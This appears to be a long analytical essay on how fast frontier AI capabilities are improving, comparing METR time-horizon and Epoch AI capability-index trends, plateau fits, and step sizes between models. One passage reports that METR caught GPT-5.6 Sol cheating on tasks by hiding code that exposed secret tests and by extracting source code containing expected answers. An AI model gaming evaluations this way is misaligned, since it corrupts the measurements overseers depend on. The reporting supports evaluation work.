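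OpenAI's internal figures show agents improving quickly on real work, but succeeding less often than test scores might suggest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that their estimated success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents in October did better on the four-to-eight-hour tasks than agents in March had done on the two-to-four-hour tasks, so the task length they could handle at a given success rate more than doubled in seven months. However, they still failed more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks, months after METR had measured a 12-hour horizon for Opus 4.6. Naam adds in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart had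 predicted.

### How much steeper the ECI became

An earlier Epoch AI analysis measured the bend by fitting two lines, joined at a breakpoint, to the scores of the 17 models that held the ECI record between December 2021 and December 2025. It tested 5,000 possible dates for the breakpoint, and 8 April 2024 gave the smallest errors.

| | Best estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Points a year before the break | 8.3 | 6 to 11 |
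| Points a year after the break | 15.5 | 13 to 18 |
| Ratio of the two rates | 1.85 | 1.3 to 3.1 |
| Date of the break | April 2024 | March 2023 to August 2024 |

A bent line will always fit the data better than a straight one, so Epoch AI applied standard penalties for the extra flexibility. The bent line still scored better. It also scored better in 80% to 90% of trials, depending on the penalty, when Epoch AI resampled the 17 models at random, allowing repeats. Using the same method, Epoch AI found a 40% speed-up in METR's horizons, with the break in October 2024. But Epoch AI didn't compare the bent line with a smooth exponential, so this analysis can't show that the change happened at one moment.

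The date seems early, since even the latest date in the interval is before September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning model. This is probably because the two lines have to meet. If scores jump, a continuous line can reach the new level only by starting to climb before the jump.

On a later page, with data up to 1 September 2026, Epoch AI drops that requirement and fits one line to 10 record-setting non-reasoning models, starting with GPT-4, and another to 13 record-setting reasoning models. The lines rise 6 and 14 points a year respectively, the rates given in the first section. The reasoning line starts in September 2024, almost 5 points above the non-reasoning line, which is about nine months of progress at the slower rate.

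Epoch AI describes the frontier's advance since then as linear, and its scores support this. The first reasoning model in the series, o1-mini, scored 136.6 in September 2024. GPT-5 scored 150.0 eleven months later, and Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 ten months after that. The gain in both periods was just under 15 points a year, whereas the second should have been faster if the slope had kept rising.

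### Why shorter windows give faster doubling times

METR's estimate of the doubling time depends heavily on the trend line's start date. In January 2026, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, which has more tasks than the original version and twice as many long ones. The table compares the two versions, with intervals where METR gives them.

| Models included | Original version, days to double | Version 1.1, days to double | Growth a year, version 1.1 |
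|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 (162 to 223) | 197 | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 165 (129 to 211) | 131 (107 to 161) | 7 times |
| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 | 17 times |

If progress really sped up, a trend line that starts later will show a faster rate because it leaves out the slow years. In the invented series from the first section, the doubling time falls from 7 months to 4 halfway through. The average over all 36 months is one doubling every 5.1 months, while the last 18 months give the current rate of one every 4 months. This is a good reason to leave out old models when estimating the current rate.

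A slope fitted to a shorter window is less precise. Its standard error is roughly s/(d√n), where s is how far models typically scatter around the line, n is the number of models and d is how widely their dates spread. With half as many models over half as much time, the slope becomes about 2.8 times as uncertain. One unusual model near either end of a short window can also tilt the line. METR gives no interval for the doubling time since 2024, but that interval should be considerably wider than the one for 2023 onwards.

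The faster figures shift easily. The doubling time since 2023 is a fifth shorter in version 1.1, although both versions used mostly the same models. The new tasks made the line steeper by lowering the horizons of two GPT-4 models by 35% and 57% and raising GPT-5's by 55%. The doubling time since 2019 hardly changed, partly because METR kept the old scores for pre-2023 models.

METR also corrected a mistake in its fitting program in March 2026, after it had calculated these doubling times. The program had penalised steep success curves, which made the horizons of strong models too long and those of weak models too short. The correction reduced recent horizons by up to 20%, or about a third of a doubling, so growth since 2024 is slightly slower than the table implies but still much faster than the long-run rate.

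Most errors of this kind affect the horizons more than the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the figures to include uncertainty in the human times. A systematic error in those times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. If every horizon is too long by the same factor, the trend line is too high but its slope is the same.

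An error that affects only part of the scale is more serious. Fithian (2026) estimates in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks that take humans 2 minutes are hardly easier for AI than tasks that take 30 minutes. Frontier models passed through that range between GPT-4 and early 2025, so some of the rapid growth in their time horizons may reflect only a small gain in ability. The ECI doesn't use human completion times and its trend still bends upward, so it is better evidence that progress sped up.

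### Signs of a second bend

METR's older tasks don't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so they can't show whether its trend line has steepened during 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, presents METR's new measurements. Newsroom America reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially, which suggests a constant doubling time and therefore no second bend.

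The newest ECI scores are more suggestive. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Google's Gemini 4 Argon had scored 166, almost exactly on the reasoning line, although Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored higher. In the 11 November issue, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2. The line predicted 168 for that week, with a 90% interval from about 164 to 174. The record is therefore about five months ahead of the line, at the top of the range that counts as ordinary variation under Epoch AI's method.

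From Claude Fable 5 to Fable 5.2, the record rose at about 27 points a year, nearly twice the previous rate. But that figure comes from two models five months apart, each with an uncertain score. A lucky release, or one large jump before a return to the old rate, could produce the same figure.

Separate evidence suggests that Anthropic has sped up. METR examined the company's internal data from August to October 2026 and, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. On the company's own benchmark index, the speed-up was 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR cautions that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Before METR's report came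 out, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders can't check much of the report.

The estimate includes models that Anthropic hasn't released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi accepts that the public models alone could fit a single jump in capability at Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model from spring 2026, with no change in the trend's slope. He argues that the unreleased models rule this out.

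Anthropic's progress can speed up without the frontier speeding up. On Epoch AI's scores, the company's public models gained about 13.5 points a year from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Opus 4.5, then about 23 points a year up to Claude Fable 5, which is 1.7 times as fast. Opus 4.5 was 3 points below the record when it came out, and Fable 5 set a new record, so about a quarter of the gain between them came from catching up with competitors. Over nearly the same months, the record rose by about 17 points a year, only slightly faster than before.

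Epoch AI says its method can reliably detect when the pace of progress doubles within two to three months, at least in simulated data. If progress across the whole frontier had doubled in speed in late 2025, the record scores of early 2026 should have risen above the trend line, and they didn't. A change that began in the second half of 2026 would only just be starting to show.

The public data therefore support one change of slope, in 2024, followed by about two years of steady progress at the faster rate. A second change is plausible, but the only evidence so far is one public record and one company's partly hidden data. The next few records should help show whether it happened. By July 2027, the frontier would reach about 177 on the ECI if it follows the current line, or about 191 at the pace between the two Fable models.

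## Whether the data can tell a bend upward from a plateau

If frontier progress were about to level off, a developer that stopped training would lose little ground. Early in 2026, three researchers argued that this might be happening, using the same METR measurements that others cite as evidence of exponential growth.

### A plateau fitted to METR's data

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, took the 15 models that METR had counted as state of the art, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and fitted a sigmoid to their time horizons:

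h = γ · σ(δ₁d + δ₂)

Here h is the horizon in minutes, d is the release date, and γ is the ceiling. The other two constants set how steep the curve is and when it rises. A sigmoid is steepest at its inflection point, halfway to the ceiling, and flattens after that. The best fit put that point at 6 June 2025, eight months before the preprint came out.

They also built a two-part model, which treats reasoning as a separate technology that multiplies whatever the base model can do:

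h = γ₁ · b · (1 + γ₂ · r)

Base capability b and reasoning capability r follow separate sigmoids, and r is zero for models without reasoning training. In a product like this, one part can keep the total growing after the other levels off. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of evenly spaced sigmoids grows exponentially at first, then slows in stages as each part levels off, and finally stops growing. In their fit, base capability passed its inflection on 21 November 2024, and reasoning was due to pass its own on 6 June 2026. After that, rapid growth would need another breakthrough as large as reasoning, and they say the data can't show whether one is coming.

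They offer this as a plausible alternative and accept that exponential growth could continue. The conference version has a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*.

### Why minutes and logarithms favour different curves

METR fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon, so predicting half the true horizon counts as the same size of error for every model. The single sigmoid instead minimises the squared error in minutes. If it gives GPT-4 a horizon of 2 minutes when the true figure is 4, the squared error is 4. If it misses METR's figure of 162 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max by only 10%, the squared error is about 260. The sigmoid's shape therefore depends almost entirely on the newest few models.

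In a rough reconstruction, a sigmoid with its inflection on 6 June 2025 that passes through 40 minutes for o1 and 137 minutes for GPT-5 levels off at about 3.7 hours. It gives GPT-4 a time horizon of about 16 seconds, which is too low by a factor of 15. That error would rule the curve out on a logarithmic scale, but it looks small on a linear scale because it amounts to less than 4 minutes.

Ge and colleagues compare five curves by their mean squared error in minutes. The last column is its square root.

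| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|
| Single sigmoid | 27 | 5 minutes |
| Two-part model with sigmoids | 204 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 minutes |
| Two-part model with flexible curves (splines) | 512 | 23 minutes |
| Two-part model with exponentials | 2,875 | 54 minutes |

The bottom row shows that the ranking depends on how the curves were fitted as well as on their shape. A two-part model with exponentials can match METR's line almost exactly if its reasoning term is close to zero, yet its error is three times as large. Only the single sigmoid was fitted to minimise the quantity in the table. METR's line minimised errors in logarithms, and the two-part models were fitted to success rates on individual tasks. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair and that they tested every curve on the data used to fit it.

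METR rejects sigmoids for its own chart because it has seen no slowdown, and because small differences in data from only the left side of the curve can produce very different ceilings. A sigmoid is hard to distinguish from an exponential early on, since the percentage by which it falls below its initial exponential equals the percentage of the ceiling it has reached. It is 10% lower at a tenth of the ceiling and 50% lower at half. With a ceiling of 120 hours, a model that would otherwise have had a 13.3-hour horizon would have 12 hours instead. That difference would be undetectable in METR's data, where the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, according to Lee (2026) in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*.

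### How the forecast did

A sigmoid's ceiling is twice its value at the inflection, so an inflection in June 2025 implies a ceiling that can be tested. GPT-5 came out two months later with a horizon of 137 minutes. The curve should have been below that level at the inflection, which puts its ceiling under about 4.6 hours. The ceiling also can't be much lower than the 2.7 hours that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had already reached.

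Newer models far exceed this range, partly because METR changed its test suite. Version 1.1 of the suite raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%. If the ceiling rises by the same factor, it lies between about 4 and 7 hours. Opus 4.6, at 12 hours, is well above that, although the low end of its interval is not. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* gives clearer evidence, reporting a horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. That whole interval is above the adjusted ceiling, so the single sigmoid failed within months.

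Mythos Preview's result is much weaker evidence about the two-part model, whose forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026. The result far exceeded both forecasts, so it gives little reason to choose between them. If GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon had doubled every 196 days, METR's long-run rate, the frontier would have been at about 4.3 hours by the end of March 2026, or just under 7 hours after the same adjustment.

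The second half of 2026 is a better test. Once reasoning passes its inflection, it can at most double, and base capability has little left to gain, so under the model the horizon can double only about once more. METR has no reliable series for these months, but the ECI record rose from 162.5 in June to 174 in November. At 14 points a year and a doubling every four months, one doubling corresponds to about 4.7 points. The rise would then amount to about two and a half doublings, or nearly two if the latest score is 3 points too high. This counts against the two-part model as well, provided ECI and the horizon still move together.

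In his essay *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander ranks the forecast first among mistaken predictions that a trend would flatten, ahead of repeated official projections that solar power would stop accelerating and birth rates would stop falling. The next model after the forecast landed far above the predicted curve.

For people who don't understand what drives a trend, he recommends Lindy's Law, which says that a process will probably continue for about as long as it already has. If AI's rapid progress began in 2019, the median forecast is that it will last another seven years. Under the distribution he assumes, a trend of age a has a s/(a + s) chance of changing within s years, so the chance that AI's trend changes within two years is 22%.

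The result of applying Lindy's Law depends heavily on the starting date. Alexander's rule counts from the last time the trend changed shape, and the public data show a change in 2024. Counted from the first reasoning models, the current trend was just over two years old in December 2026, so the chance of another change within two years is nearly half, and that change could be upward. The rule is also meant for cases where people know nothing else about the trend, but they know quite a lot about AI's inputs, including that developers can't keep multiplying RL compute by ten. Lindy's Law is a reasonable reply to someone who announces a plateau without explaining what would cause it, but it is weak evidence that this particular trend will last.

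### Equal multiples are not equal gains

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of the time a human needs for a task makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Drew Nguyen and William Fithian tested this assumption on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They replaced the straight line relating difficulty to the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve, whose only constraint was that longer tasks could not be easier.

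The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although METR's chart shows these two tenfold increases as equal.

To check that the extra flexibility wasn't fitting noise, Nguyen and Fithian repeatedly left out a fifth of the task families and predicted the results on those families. Their method did better than a METR-style baseline on all 12 accuracy measures. Much of the improvement came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the old and new success curves nearly coincide, so the reanalysis gives no reason to lower their estimated horizons.

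The method gives each model an ability score as well as a horizon in minutes. When these scores are stretched and shifted to fit, they match METR's published horizons on a logarithmic scale surprisingly well (R² = 0.996, almost perfect), and more closely than the corrected horizons do. This is probably because a model's ability score depends on its results across all the tasks, not just those between 2 and 30 minutes.

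This eases the earlier worry that the flat stretch had exaggerated progress between GPT-4 and early 2025, because METR's chart tracks ability closely in those years too. The chart's weakness is its axis label. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but they think a number that tracks ability this closely shouldn't be called a time horizon if the relationship with human time isn't linear.

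They also warn that nobody knows how task length relates to difficulty for AI beyond a day. If 100-hour tasks are hardly harder for AI than 20-hour tasks, a small gain in ability will raise horizons sharply, but if they are much harder, a real advance will look like a plateau.

### What survives a change of scale

Gregory Lewis makes a more general objection in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*. Measuring how fast something is improving requires a scale on which one unit always means the same amount of improvement. AI capability has no such scale, unlike temperature. The ECI's units come from assuming an S-shaped relationship between ability and test scores, but one made of straight lines fits the data about equally well.

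On METR's tests, Lewis finds that each extra 6 percentage points of total score corresponds to about one doubling of the time horizon, so the same results are linear when measured by score and exponential when measured in minutes. He suspects the exponential describes people more than AI, because the time a person needs for a task rises very quickly as the task gets harder for them.

Benchmarks scored as percentages have the opposite problem, because their scores have to flatten as they near 100%. *Large language models are not improving exponentially* points out that an exponential fitted to GDPval, one such benchmark, would have passed 100% in April 2026. These scores are therefore poor evidence of either exponential growth or a plateau. A model that goes from 50% to 90% and then to 98.8% gains 40 points and then about 9, but its odds of a correct answer rise about ninefold each time.

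A sharp corner in a progress curve remains under any smooth change of scale. In the invented series from the first section, the doubling time fell from 7 months to 4 at month 18. On a logarithmic axis, the slope becomes 1.75 times as steep at that point. On an axis in minutes, it rises from about 2.4 minutes a month just before the corner to 4.1 just after, which is also 1.75 times before rounding. Any smooth change of scale multiplies both slopes by the same number at that point, so the corner remains. Gradual curvature does depend on the scale, because stretching the axis can create or remove it.

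| Claim | Does it survive a change of scale? |
|---|---|
| Newer frontier models are better than older ones | Yes |
| Progress has stopped completely | Yes |
| Progress suddenly changed pace on a certain date | Yes, if the scale is smooth at that point |
| Progress is linear, or exponential | No |
| Progress is gradually speeding up or slowing down | No |
| Progress is now twice as fast as two years ago | Only if a unit means the same at both levels |

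The last row covers METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed. METR compared recent points on Anthropic's benchmark index with earlier points lower on the scale, so the finding would be wrong if points had become easier to gain.

The case for a 2024 acceleration is strongest if the change was sudden, as the jump to reasoning models suggests, although Epoch AI couldn't rule out a gradual change. The case also depends on the scale being smooth in that region, which Lewis doubts for both the ECI and the time horizon. Many new benchmarks appeared from 2024 onwards, mostly in maths, coding and multi-step reasoning. Lewis estimates that they separate strong models from weak ones about 1.5 times as sharply as older benchmarks do. If so, the scale may have started to favour what reasoning models do best just as those models arrived.

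METR's suite has a similar join. Roughly the easiest quarter of its tasks are single steps in software work, and most of the rest are longer projects. To complete a project, a model must get many steps right in a row, which magnifies small differences between models. Steady progress would then produce a steeper line once models moved on to the projects, and METR's scores do speed up at about that point. The two trend lines could therefore share a distortion, which would make their agreement weaker evidence than it seems. WeirdML, the measure on which Epoch AI found no acceleration, is a single benchmark with no such join.

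Lewis calls his evidence far from conclusive. Sharper benchmarks are also consistent with a real acceleration that the ECI measured correctly, and he didn't refit the index on older or newer benchmarks alone. Nguyen and Fithian's reanalysis can't settle the question because it assumes that all tasks separate strong models from weak ones equally sharply. The 2024 bend is still more likely real than not, since reasoning training gives it a known cause. But its size, roughly a doubling of the pace, is less certain than the published intervals suggest.

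Lewis considers money the least bad measure. The amount customers will pay for an upgrade shows what the improvement is worth to them, but not how much more capable the new model is.

### The top of METR's scale

To measure a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model can do and tasks that it can't. Frontier models now complete many of the longest tasks, so few are left to show where their success rate drops to half. The interval for Mythos Preview's horizon covers about 2.7 doublings. At one doubling every four months, that is almost 11 months of progress, so a single measurement can't show whether the model was ahead of the trend or behind it.

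Because so few tasks are informative, scoring decisions can greatly affect the estimated horizon. Lewis reports that changing all of Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks to successes lowers its horizon by about 25%, because the fitted curve becomes steeper and crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

METR (2026) detected more cheating from GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from mid-2026, than from any other public model on the same harness. In one task, the model's trial submissions included hidden code that exposed the secret tests, and in another, the model extracted source code that contained the expected answer. Its estimated time horizon depends on how METR treats such attempts.

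| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

If the frontier had doubled every four months from Opus 4.6's 12 hours, it would have reached about 27 hours by late June. The top row therefore looks like a plateau and the bottom row like a hockey stick, though both describe the same model on the same tasks. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It based its conclusion that the model was not far beyond the state of the art partly on other benchmarks and partly on the long-term trend, so that conclusion isn't independent evidence about the trend.

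The longer tasks that METR added in November should help, although Kinniment and colleagues say in their title that capabilities are getting harder to measure. The human completion times are a particular problem because ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether the strongest people METR timed had attempted its hardest tasks. If they did, the recorded times for those tasks are too short, and the published trend is flatter than it should be.

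The new tasks create another join in the scale, in the range the next models will pass through, so a bend there could come from the models or from the tasks. The bend would be more convincing if several successive models had attempted the same long tasks and the later ones had improved on the earlier ones faster than before.

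## How large the steps between successive models are

The trend line on the ECI comes mostly from many small jumps rather than a few large ones. Since GPT-4, 17 models have set a new record. This table shows how much each one raised the record, calculated from Epoch AI's scores as of 1 September 2026.

| New record-holder | Release date | ECI | Gain over the last record | Days since the last record |
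|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 Mar 2023 | 126.2 | | |
| Claude 3 Opus | 29 Feb 2024 | 126.5 | 0.3 | 352 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 9 Apr 2024 | 127.6 | 1.1 | 40 |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 128.8 | 1.2 | 34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 Jun 2024 | 130.0 | 1.2 | 38 |
| o1-mini | 12 Sep 2024 | 136.6 | 6.6 | 84 |
| o1 | 17 Dec 2024 | 142.7 | 6.0 | 96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 Mar 2025 | 144.6 | 2.0 | 104 |
| o3 | 16 Apr 2025 | 147.1 | 2.4 | 16 |
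| o3-pro | 10 Jun 2025 | 147.5 | 0.5 | 55 |
| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | 150.0 | 2.5 | 58 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 Oct 2025 | 150.3 | 0.3 | 61 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 Nov 2025 | 153.1 | 2.8 | 42 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 Dec 2025 | 155.1 | 2.0 | 23 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 Feb 2026 | 156.2 | 1.2 | 56 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 Mar 2026 | 158.6 | 2.3 | 28 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 Apr 2026 | 161.7 | 3.2 | 49 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 Jun 2026 | 162.5 | 0.8 | 47 |

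The median step between successive records is 2.0 points, and the median gap is 49 days. At 14 points a year, 49 days of progress is 1.9 points, so the typical step is about as large as expected for the time since the previous record. The clear exceptions are the steps to o1-mini and o1. Together they account for about a third of the rise since GPT-4, and each would have taken about a year at the pace of the models before them. (OpenAI released o1-preview on the same day as o1-mini, and it scored about a point less.)

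Most of the other steps are smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. Only o1-mini and o1 have 90% intervals entirely above the interval or fixed score of the record-holder they replaced. This test is strict, because two scores can differ reliably even when their intervals overlap a little. A fairer test compares new models with the last clear winner until one scores above it with no overlap. That gives six steps since GPT-4: o1-mini, o1, o3, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro. This is about one every three and a half months since September 2024, though the count is a little generous because GPT-5's fixed score has no interval.

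The newest record, Claude Fable 5.2's 174, may be a larger step. The previous record was above 166, so the gain was less than 8 points but may have been as large as o1's. Epoch AI has also changed how it estimates the index, so scores from before and after the change may not match exactly. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) presents the new version, which has better-justified uncertainty and can compare two models directly.

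Customers who stay with one developer can see bigger steps than the record shows. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 5.5 points higher than Opus 4.1, and Opus 4.6 added another 5.0 ten weeks later, though part of each gain was Anthropic catching up.

A new model's main gain can also be lower cost or higher speed. Artificial Analysis (2026), a benchmarking company, found that GPT-6 Astra scored 6 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on the company's index. That only tied Claude Fable 5.1, but Astra cost about 40% as much per task. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, up from 65.7% for Sol, and took about half the time per task. Some releases are also worse in daily use. The blogger thezvi, in *AI #197*, judges GPT-6.2 Astra more intelligent than its predecessors but less useful in many ways, and mostly continues to use Claude Opus 5.5.

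### How long a model stays on top

GPT-4 held the ECI record for 352 days. Epoch AI found that, as of June 2026, none of the 17 models that led after GPT-4 had held it for much more than three months, and the median was about seven weeks. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* interprets this as a sign of fiercer competition, with jumps that come faster but are smaller than those of GPT-4 and the first reasoning models.

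Some of these changes at the top are too small to mean much. In the scores Epoch AI used for the study, Claude Fable 5 was 0.3 points behind GPT-5.5 Pro. By September, after Epoch AI had added data and re-estimated the scores, it was 0.8 points ahead. Epoch AI counts a model as the new leader if it beats the top score by any amount, and acknowledges that under a stricter rule several of the leads would have lasted longer.

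A model typically holds the record for seven weeks, but companies hold it for longer. In the table above, only 9 of the 17 changes moved the record to a different company. In the other 8, OpenAI beat its own model. From September 2024 to June 2026, OpenAI held the record for all but 39 days, when Google held it.

The same scores give a rough estimate of how long OpenAI would have kept its lead if it had stopped releasing new models. After each of its ten record scores since o1-mini, another company took a median of 108 days to release a higher-scoring model, with a range of 42 to 216 days. A developer that stopped at the frontier would therefore typically have lost the technical lead in three or four months, although a rival that is half a point ahead on an index may not take any customers.

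### Why hard benchmarks seem to fall suddenly

Progress looks much more dramatic on individual benchmarks than on the ECI. Epoch AI says benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, and some have saturated faster. This table compares six models' scores on an earlier edition of the ECI with their scores on two maths tests. The mock AIME consists of practice papers for an American school competition, and FrontierMath (Tiers 1 to 3 here) is much harder.

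| Model | Release | ECI | Mock AIME | FrontierMath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Mar 2023 | 125.7 | 1% | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Jun 2024 | 130.0 | 7% | 1% |
| o1-mini | Sep 2024 | 136.8 | 47% | 1% |
| o3-mini | Jan 2025 | 140.5 | 77% | 11% |
| o3 | Apr 2025 | 144.3 | 84% | 10% |
| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | 149.6 | 91% | 27% |

On the mock AIME, the first 4 points of ability added 6 percentage points to the score, the next 10 or so added 70, and the last 9 added only 14. The formula behind the ECI predicts this pattern for any score that has to stay between 0% and 100%. If p is the share of problems a model solves, a small gain in ability raises p in proportion to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a score of 50% and about 0.01 at 1% or 99%. The same gain therefore moves the score about 25 times as much in the middle of the range as near either end. Even if ability rises at a steady rate, a benchmark's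 curve is flat at first, then steep, then flat again.

The steep part lasts longer when the problems vary more in difficulty. If ability rises by 14 points a year, scores on a test with problems of very similar difficulty might go from 5% to 95% in one year, while a test with a wider range might take three. On the first test, a typical 2-point step in ability adds about 20 percentage points when the score is near 50%, but only 3 when it is at 95%. People could therefore mistake the same gain in ability for a breakthrough or a plateau, depending on the starting score.

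The fastest recent gain was on ARC-AGI-3, which makes models work out the rules of unfamiliar games without instructions. When it launched in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.50%. Buntz (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* that Astra reached 62.7% on the standard harness at the start of September. Its 99.9% with an OpenAI-specific adapter isn't comparable with the launch score. In the ECI's formula, going from 0.5% to 62.7% takes the same increase in ability as going from 37.3% to 99.5%. So the models improved a lot in those months, but the low launch scores didn't show how much they had improved before that.

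When scores on a benchmark rise quickly, models have become good at that kind of problem, which doesn't show that progress as a whole has changed speed. Tests on which models improved quickly are easy to pick out, but in July 2026, Bogaart and colleagues reported little evidence that models learned from experience on EBR-bench, which has them play a complex board game repeatedly.

### The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview

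People who argued in spring 2026 that the steps were getting larger mainly cited Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic announced it in April, two months after Claude Opus 4.6, and it was strikingly good at finding software vulnerabilities.

Todd reports that Mythos Preview looked like about six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which probably has more coding and agentic tasks. Based on how the index had tracked METR's results, he expected the model to have a time horizon of about 40 hours at 50% success and 6 hours at 80%.

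The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of claims about language models, objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that METR's chart covers only software tasks and counts a model as able to do a task if it succeeds half the time. He suspects that much of the recent improvement came more from tools such as code interpreters and automatic checking than from larger models. He also cites a chart by Ramez Naam in which Mythos Preview is close to the trend on the ECI, which covers a broader range of tests.

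But Epoch AI had no official score for the model. A reader pointed out under Todd's post that Naam had converted Anthropic's figures to Epoch AI's scale, so both sides were relying on the same data. The converted score was about 161, which Todd had heard was slightly too high.

The two readings are compatible because Mythos Preview was a large step for Anthropic but an ordinary one for the frontier. It scored about 6 points more than Opus 4.6, which had scored 155, and the frontier usually takes five months to gain that much. But OpenAI was ahead of Anthropic at the time. The record was 158.6 and the trend line had reached about 159.5, so Mythos Preview was only about six weeks ahead of the trend. That is well within normal variation, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7 later the same month.

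Todd thought the most likely explanations were chance, catching up, or an unusually large increase in training compute. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests a model about five times as large. A developer can increase its compute fivefold once, but not every few months. If extra compute was the cause, the model brought forward later progress, and the following steps should have been smaller.

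His test was whether the next one or two big releases would also be above the trend line. GPT-5.5 Pro was 1.6 points above it and Claude Fable 5 was 0.5 above, although both models helped determine where the line runs. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 were each about 2 points below it. On 1 September, twelve weeks after its release, Fable 5 still had the highest score in Epoch AI's data. This looks much more like one big step than the start of an acceleration. METR's measurement didn't settle the matter, because its wide interval includes both Todd's guess of 40 hours and much lower values. Claude Fable 5.2 was well above the line in November, but that was seven months after Mythos Preview, too long a gap to credit the result to that model.

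### What counts as a new model

A new model name can mean new pretraining, further post-training, or just a version that uses more compute per answer. Five of the 17 record-holders are OpenAI's "pro" versions, which use more compute per answer. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 3.0 points more than GPT-5.5, which came out on the same day. The difference was 2.1 points for GPT-5.4 and 1.8 for GPT-5.2. Extra compute per answer can therefore raise the score by as much as a typical new record does.

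Version numbers don't show how large a step is. Going from Opus 4.5 to 4.6 added more than going from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5. GPT-5.1 scored slightly lower than GPT-5, and GPT-5.2 then gained 3.7 points in four weeks. Sevilla and colleagues suspect that GPT-5.2 may use a different base model, which would be consistent with that jump.

A large step doesn't require a larger training run. GPT-4.5, from February 2025, was a very large model without reasoning training. It beat GPT-4o by about 9 points but scored 5 points below o1, which was already out. GPT-5 came five months later and scored 12 points more than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI believes GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, and gives a speculative estimate of about 6.6 × 10^25 operations for GPT-5. Reasoning training seems to have raised scores more at that point than another increase in pretraining would have.

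DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, provides clearer evidence because it publishes how it builds them. It made R1 by training the base model behind DeepSeek-V3 to reason, and R1 scored 6.6 points more than V3 less than a month after V3's release. That gain equals o1-mini's and required no new pretraining run. DeepSeek kept building on the same base, with some additional pretraining, through V3.2, which it released in December 2025. In the eleven months from V3 to V3.2, its score rose by 13.4 points, or about 14 points a year, which matches the frontier's rate. Epoch AI estimates that total training compute rose by only about a quarter between the March 2025 update of V3 and V3.2.

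DeepSeek then used more than twice as much compute on a new model, V4 Pro, which came out in April 2026 and scored only 2.8 points more than V3.2. A version from August added another 5.9 points. If that version has the same base, as its name suggests, the follow-up training added about twice as many points as the new base did. Pretraining can still be useful, since Khatri and colleagues found that a better base can raise the level that later training reaches. DeepSeek was also behind the frontier throughout and could follow methods that others had shown to work. But a developer can apparently keep pace for about a year by training an existing base further, which costs less than training a new one.

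The American companies disclose less about their 2026 models. OpenAI charges 2.5 times as much for GPT-6 Astra as for GPT-5.6 Sol. By Todd's reasoning, this suggests a larger model, though a company can also raise its price because customers will pay it. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 has a knowledge cutoff of June 2026, the month Fable 5 came out, so Anthropic must have trained it on newer text, either in a new pretraining run or by continuing an old one. Fable 5.2 costs 20% less than Fable 5.1, so there is no sign that its record score came from a larger model.

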